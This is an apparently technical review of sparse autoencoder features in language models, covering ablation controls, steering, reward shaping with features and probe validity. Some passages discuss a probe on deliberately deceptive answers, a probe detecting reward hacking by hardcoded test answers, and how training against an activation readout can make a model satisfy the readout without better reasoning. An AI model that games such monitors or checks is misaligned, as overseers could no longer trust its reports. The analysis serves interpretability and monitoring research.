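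The range of 45% to 90% includes features with small effects. In the main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, meaning the added words raised their average by at least 0.8 standard deviations. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the share with a large effect was 46% on one dataset and 25% on the other.

The second test is very strict, because a persistent search for counterexamples will find them for almost any imperfect detector. Even good features have some exceptions because of absorption. Running the same search on features with an undisputed meaning, such as French text, would show how often a good feature fails. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features can't detect.

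The critique does not test the features that Galichin and colleagues selected, because Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but chose features differently. ReasonScore seems, if anything, more exposed to the problem, since it selects features by their response to a list of words. The new features in the difficulty study look vulnerable too. A researcher could test the first of them by inserting "The final answer is" into a text about gardening and checking whether the feature fires. The features that Shi and colleagues linked to other subjects did not come from a word list, but they have not been tested in these ways either.

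The distinction matters when developers use such features in training, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* did in a further experiment. GRPO has no signal to learn from when all eight answers to a problem earn the same reward, so in those cases the team rewarded each answer for the activity of its reasoning features. They also used the features to adjust how strongly each token influenced training. The average score was 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. But another table in the paper gives ordinary training 37.6%, and most of the 1.7-point gap comes from two extra problems solved on AIME 2024. If the features mainly detect words typical of reasoning, this reward would encourage the model to write more of those words, whether or not its reasoning improved.

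## Interventions that test whether a model uses a feature

A probe can read information that has no effect on what the model does. Suppose a tiny network stores whether a statement is true in two coordinates, a and b, which are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The network outputs 2a, so b has no effect. A linear probe with an L2 penalty gives the two coordinates equal weights, because they predict truth equally well. The probe is perfectly accurate, yet half of its score comes from b. More data of the same kind would not show that the network doesn't use b, but setting b to zero would, because the output would stay the same.

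Before they had SAEs, researchers already distinguished between information a probe can read and information a model uses. In amnesic probing, introduced in 2021, they remove the information the probe reads and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality* that this work found a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the probed property matters for the task.

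### From a changed output to a used feature

The usual argument from an ablation has these steps:

1. The model's behaviour changed when researchers set a feature to zero.
2. The change came from removing the feature, not from errors in the SAE's reconstruction.
3. The edited activations were normal enough for the later layers to process as usual.
4. The ablation removed the concept in the feature's label and nothing else.
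5. Therefore, the model uses that concept to produce the behaviour.

Step 2 fails when researchers replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the reconstruction itself harms the model. In the robot study by Jin and colleagues, reconstruction alone roughly halved OpenVLA's success rate. A simple remedy is to add the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this with a procedure from Templeton and colleagues. They compute the error e = x − x̂, change feature i from its value fᵢ to a chosen value α, decode, and add e. If dᵢ is the feature's direction, the result is

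x′ = x + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ

An ablation sets α = 0, which subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged. The rest includes the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which may contain some of the concept.

Step 3 is doubtful when the new value is unusual. If a feature is between 3 and 5 on every token, setting it to zero produces an activation that the later layers have never processed. Multiplying a feature by −10, as Demircan and colleagues did with Llama's TD feature, goes much further outside the normal range. A gentler test replaces the feature's value with its value on a similar text that lacks the concept. Researchers can also reduce the feature gradually and check whether the behaviour changes while its values are still normal.

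Step 4 fails when a feature represents more than one concept. If a feature has a value of 10 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with another direction that the model reads, ablating the feature also lowers the value along that other direction by 3. For example, the feature for "short" in Gemma-2-2B contains part of the "starts with S" direction. Measuring behaviours that should not depend on the concept helps expose these side effects.

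Backup routes can make a feature look unused when the model does use it. If a network's output is the larger of a and b, and both are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, although the network uses both. The output changes only when both are set to 0. Later layers can also use information elsewhere in the activations to recompute what an ablation removed. An ablation that has no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

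### Matched controls

Two controls would suit the ablation of Llama's TD feature, or any other ablation. One keeps the same reconstruction but ablates nothing. The other ablates different features that match the target feature in firing rate and in how much they change the activation. When several features are ablated together, the size of the change is the length of the vector Σ fᵢdᵢ, not the sum of the individual lengths, because overlapping directions can reinforce or cancel each other.

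Suppose a model solves 80% of problems normally and 74% when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. Ablating any one of 20 matched features lowers this to between 69% and 73%, and ablating the feature of interest lowers it to 52%. Of the total drop of 28 percentage points, only about 17 to 21 are specific to that feature.

A random control set that matches the tested features only in number is too weak a comparison. If 100 of an SAE's 16,384 features are active on a token, a random set of 16 contains 0.1 active features on average. Ablating this set would change nothing on about nine tokens in ten, so almost any set of active features would have a larger effect.

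### A truth probe and the model's answers

Tiwari and colleagues tested to what extent the features that determine a probe's readout also determine the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements on subjects such as cities and inventors and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe, a single direction w in layer 20, separates true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The SAE, from Gemma Scope, has 16,384 features.

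Like a reward model's score, the probe's readout splits into feature contributions, so each feature i has a fixed weight, w·dᵢ. The team ranked the features by the size of this weight. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in each feature affects the model's margin, which is its score for "True" minus its score for "False".

The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. The expected overlaps by chance are 0.02, 0.6 and 2.4, so the overlap is real but small. Over all the features, the rank correlation was 0.10.

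The team then subtracted the contributions of different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in probe readout |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 16% |
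| Top of the model ranking | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features at the top of the probe ranking moved the readout about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. A smaller change to the activation can't explain the fewer flips, because removing the top probe features took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%). This comparison is more informative than the one with random features, which the team matched only by number.

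The features in the top row of the table flipped the most answers, which complicates the paper's title. The team chose them by looking for a small set whose contributions, weights times activations, reproduce the probe's readout. The probe was therefore a good guide to behaviour once the method accounted for which features fire. The probe ranking ignores this, and a feature with a large weight contributes nothing if its value is always zero. Tiwari and colleagues so limit their conclusion to rankings based on the probe's weights alone.

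Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing the features that were high in both rankings flipped 12.1%, so Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these features account for two thirds of the direction's effect. But removing them shifted the probe's readout by only 5%, so much of their effect may come through parts of the activation that the probe does not read. Checking whether both ablations flip the same answers would help settle this.

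They also take the direction of the flips as a sign that the features are causal. The model's answer flipped on 90 of 800 statements, and 86 of those flips went from "True" to "False". But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so about 80 flips would have gone that way if both answers had been equally easy to flip. Accuracy also fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation did not make the model more honest.

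The gap between the feature sets was also smaller in a stricter test, in which the team chose the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating features high only in the probe ranking flipped 8.5%. The flip rate also depended on the number of features ablated. It peaked at 31% with 96 features from both rankings but was only 10% with 126, because the additional features pushed the answers the other way.

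Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a Qwen3-8B probe that detects reward hacking by distinguishing correct code from code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. The method failed because the Qwen-Scope SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's margin between the two kinds of code, leaving the rest in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 selected features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions, but only 2.1% on the original activations. Researchers should therefore check how much of a probe's signal an SAE retains before using its features to explain the probe.

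### Steering with features

Ablating a feature tests whether the behaviour depends on it, while amplifying the feature tests whether it can change the behaviour, even if the model would not normally have activated it. Changing a model's output by amplifying a feature is called steering.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to make the model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

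3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. This scoring penalises amplifying a feature until the text becomes incoherent, which is the easy way to include a concept.

When Wu and colleagues compared ways to steer a model toward a concept, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAE features did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detecting concepts. Difference-in-means steers with the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It used up to 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAE learned its features without labels. Not needing labels is only a modest advantage for someone who can easily generate such examples with a language model, as Wu and colleagues did.

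Later studies traced much of the poor steering to the choice of features. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), most features reflect patterns in the input or affect the output, but few do both. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature describe only the input patterns. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE's steering score. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the SAE then did better than every other method that edits activations, and at another layer it reached 90.7% of the best method's score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports higher scores on three models after selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token.

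Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labels, matching features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering with these features came close to the performance of finetuning with adapters, but not to that of prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each forum, so the result shows how well an SAE steers towards concepts it represents well. A user with a particular concept in mind may not find a suitable feature.

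These results matter for any search in reinforcement learning that selects features by correlation, because the feature that best tracks a reward may be a poor choice for changing what the model does. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that, for steering in general, the features with the highest statistical scores were not the most effective set. It suggests adding features whose directions are similar to a probe's, since a concept may have split across several features.

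### A policy that chooses features

Reinforcement learning can also choose the features. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to steer Gemma 2 2B, whose own weights stay fixed. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. The small network, the policy, receives the residual stream at one layer and scores about 16,000 SAE features.
2. A mask limits the choice to a starting set of common features and those that have already fired during the answer.
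3. The policy picks one feature, and the method adds that feature's direction to the activation, multiplied by a fixed strength.
4. The answer earns a reward of 1 or 0, for example for being correct.
5. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy, using a second network that predicts the reward.

Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 54.6% to 55.7% on the maths problems in GSM8K. But the unsteered model often failed to answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions with one of the permitted letters. In a separate comparison, forcing it to choose a letter raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19% without steering, while the learned policy reached 55.55%. About nine tenths of the MMLU gain could therefore come from the answer format.

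Cho and colleagues used two tests to compare the policy with simpler ways of choosing a feature. The first was BBQ, which tests for social bias, here with questions that don't contain enough information to answer. The second was HarmBench, where the score is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses.

| Choice of feature | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.2 | 41.5 |
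| Random | 58.4 | 45.4 |
| Most active | 59.9 | 48.0 |
| Learned policy | 65.9 | 49.1 |

On HarmBench, always amplifying the most active feature gave most of the improvement, and even random features helped. The learned policy's lead of 1.1 points is smaller than its standard deviation over three seeds (1.6 points). On BBQ, the policy's choice of feature did matter, although its score varied by 3.0 points between seeds.

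Neither comparison shows that the policy needs SAE features. Cho and colleagues don't report baselines in which the policy chooses from the same number of random directions or outputs a whole steering vector itself. A policy that can output any vector can do everything this one does, so the SAE could help only by making the search easier or the result more readable.

They present the log of chosen features as the main benefit, but they also found that a feature's label poorly predicts the effect of amplifying it. On GSM8K, a feature labelled as instances of the word "vice" corrected 11 answers and spoiled 4, while one labelled "mathematical expressions or equations" corrected 1 and spoiled 10. If the policy chose among hundreds of features, a few such lopsided counts would occur by chance. Amplifying the same features on new problems would show which effects are real.

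### Credit for individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a decisive step gets no more credit than a filler word. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a frozen SAE to adjust the advantage of each token. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a program marks them as correct or incorrect. For each token t, the method then finds the tokens with the most similar SAE features in each of the other answers and averages these similarities, separately for correct answers (s⁺) and incorrect ones (s⁻). The token's score and its new advantage are

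Sₜ = ρ (sₜ⁺ − sₜ⁻)

Aₜ = A + 2 Ŝₜ

Here A is the ordinary GRPO advantage, and Ŝₜ is the score rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the batch. The factor ρ is 1 when half the answers are correct and shrinks as the split becomes less even. With two correct answers out of eight, ρ is 0.5.

Suppose four of the eight answers are correct, so that A is +1 for each correct answer. A token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 2.6 if Ŝ = 0.8 and −0.6 if Ŝ = −0.8. In the second case, training discourages the token even though the answer was right. The SAE typically contributes more to the advantage than the outcome does.

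The table shows average accuracy in percent on six maths benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that weights each update by the probability of the whole answer rather than of individual tokens.

| Model | GRPO | With SAEPO | GSPO | With SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 43.1 |

Gains on two coding benchmarks ranged from 0.5 to 5.6 points. In every combination of model, algorithm and type of task, SAEPO also had a higher average than three other methods of assigning credit to tokens. The improvement is unlikely to be noise, since over three seeds on the smallest model SAEPO averaged 39.3%, compared with 36.0% for GRPO and 36.8% for the best of the other methods.

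It is less certain that an SAE is needed. Comparing raw activations instead of features gave 36.5%, only about a third of the gain over GRPO that features gave. But cosine similarity can be high for all pairs of tokens when a few very large coordinates dominate the activations, as they do in the earlier Qwen model that Delisle and Tan studied. Subtracting the dominant direction first would test raw activations more fairly.

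Zhao and colleagues also trained three encoders of equal size on the model's own maths answers. The SAE reached 40.1%, an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty 38.5%, and a network trained to predict whether the answer was correct 35.4%. The autoencoder without the penalty achieved nearly two thirds of the SAE's gain over GRPO. The SAE's lead of 1.6 points is about twice the difference expected between two runs that vary only by seed, so sparsity probably helps, but a single comparison can't settle it. Their ablations don't include an SAE with a frozen random encoder, which would test whether the features have to be learned.

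To check what the score measures, the team had a language model make small changes to individual steps. Introducing an error, such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average. Correcting an error raised it by 0.16 standard deviations. Adding an error also cut the share of continuations in which the model reached the right answer from 74% to 17%.

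These tests show that the score responds to errors, but not that it measures correctness. The number 25 is also less likely than 24 to appear in the other correct answers, so a method that only compared words might produce the same response. Rewording a step without changing its correctness would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Readouts as training targets

A readout that measures a property well can stop doing so once training rewards it. Suppose the readout is r = t + n, where t is the quality of the reasoning and n is everything else that affects the readout, such as the number of times "therefore" appears. If t and n are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the readout's correlation with quality is 0.71. The expected quality of an answer with readout r is then r/2, so choosing answers with high readouts already raises n as much as t on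 average.

Training can make this worse because it produces new answers instead of choosing among existing ones. If adding "therefore" is easier than reasoning better, the model can learn to raise n while t stays the same. The correlation measured before training is weak evidence about these new answers.

The activations can also change while the answers stay the same. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features at the top of the probe ranking, the readout shifted by 16%, but 94% of answers were unchanged. This suggests that training against that probe could in principle change the readout while leaving most answers the same, though they did not test such training.

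SAEPO is less exposed to this problem than a fixed reward for certain features, such as the one in the study of problem difficulty. A program still checks the final answers, and the method compares each token with new correct and incorrect answers at every step. A model also can't raise its average score, because the method rescales the scores in each batch. But training still favours tokens that resemble those in correct answers, whether or not they helped.

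Zhao and colleagues checked that the frozen SAE still fitted the model after training. On the same maths texts, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions fell only from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, and about 94% of the 1,000 most common features remained among the most common. The features therefore still describe the activations, but the score may no longer follow correctness. Repeating the edited-step test on the trained model would check this directly.

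Developers who train a model on one readout can hold out a second and compare both with a measure that does not depend on activations, such as hidden tests for code. If the score on the training readout improves but the results on the hidden tests do not, the model has probably learned to satisfy the readout. A new probe, trained on labelled activations from the final model, can then show whether the activations still contain the information in a different form.
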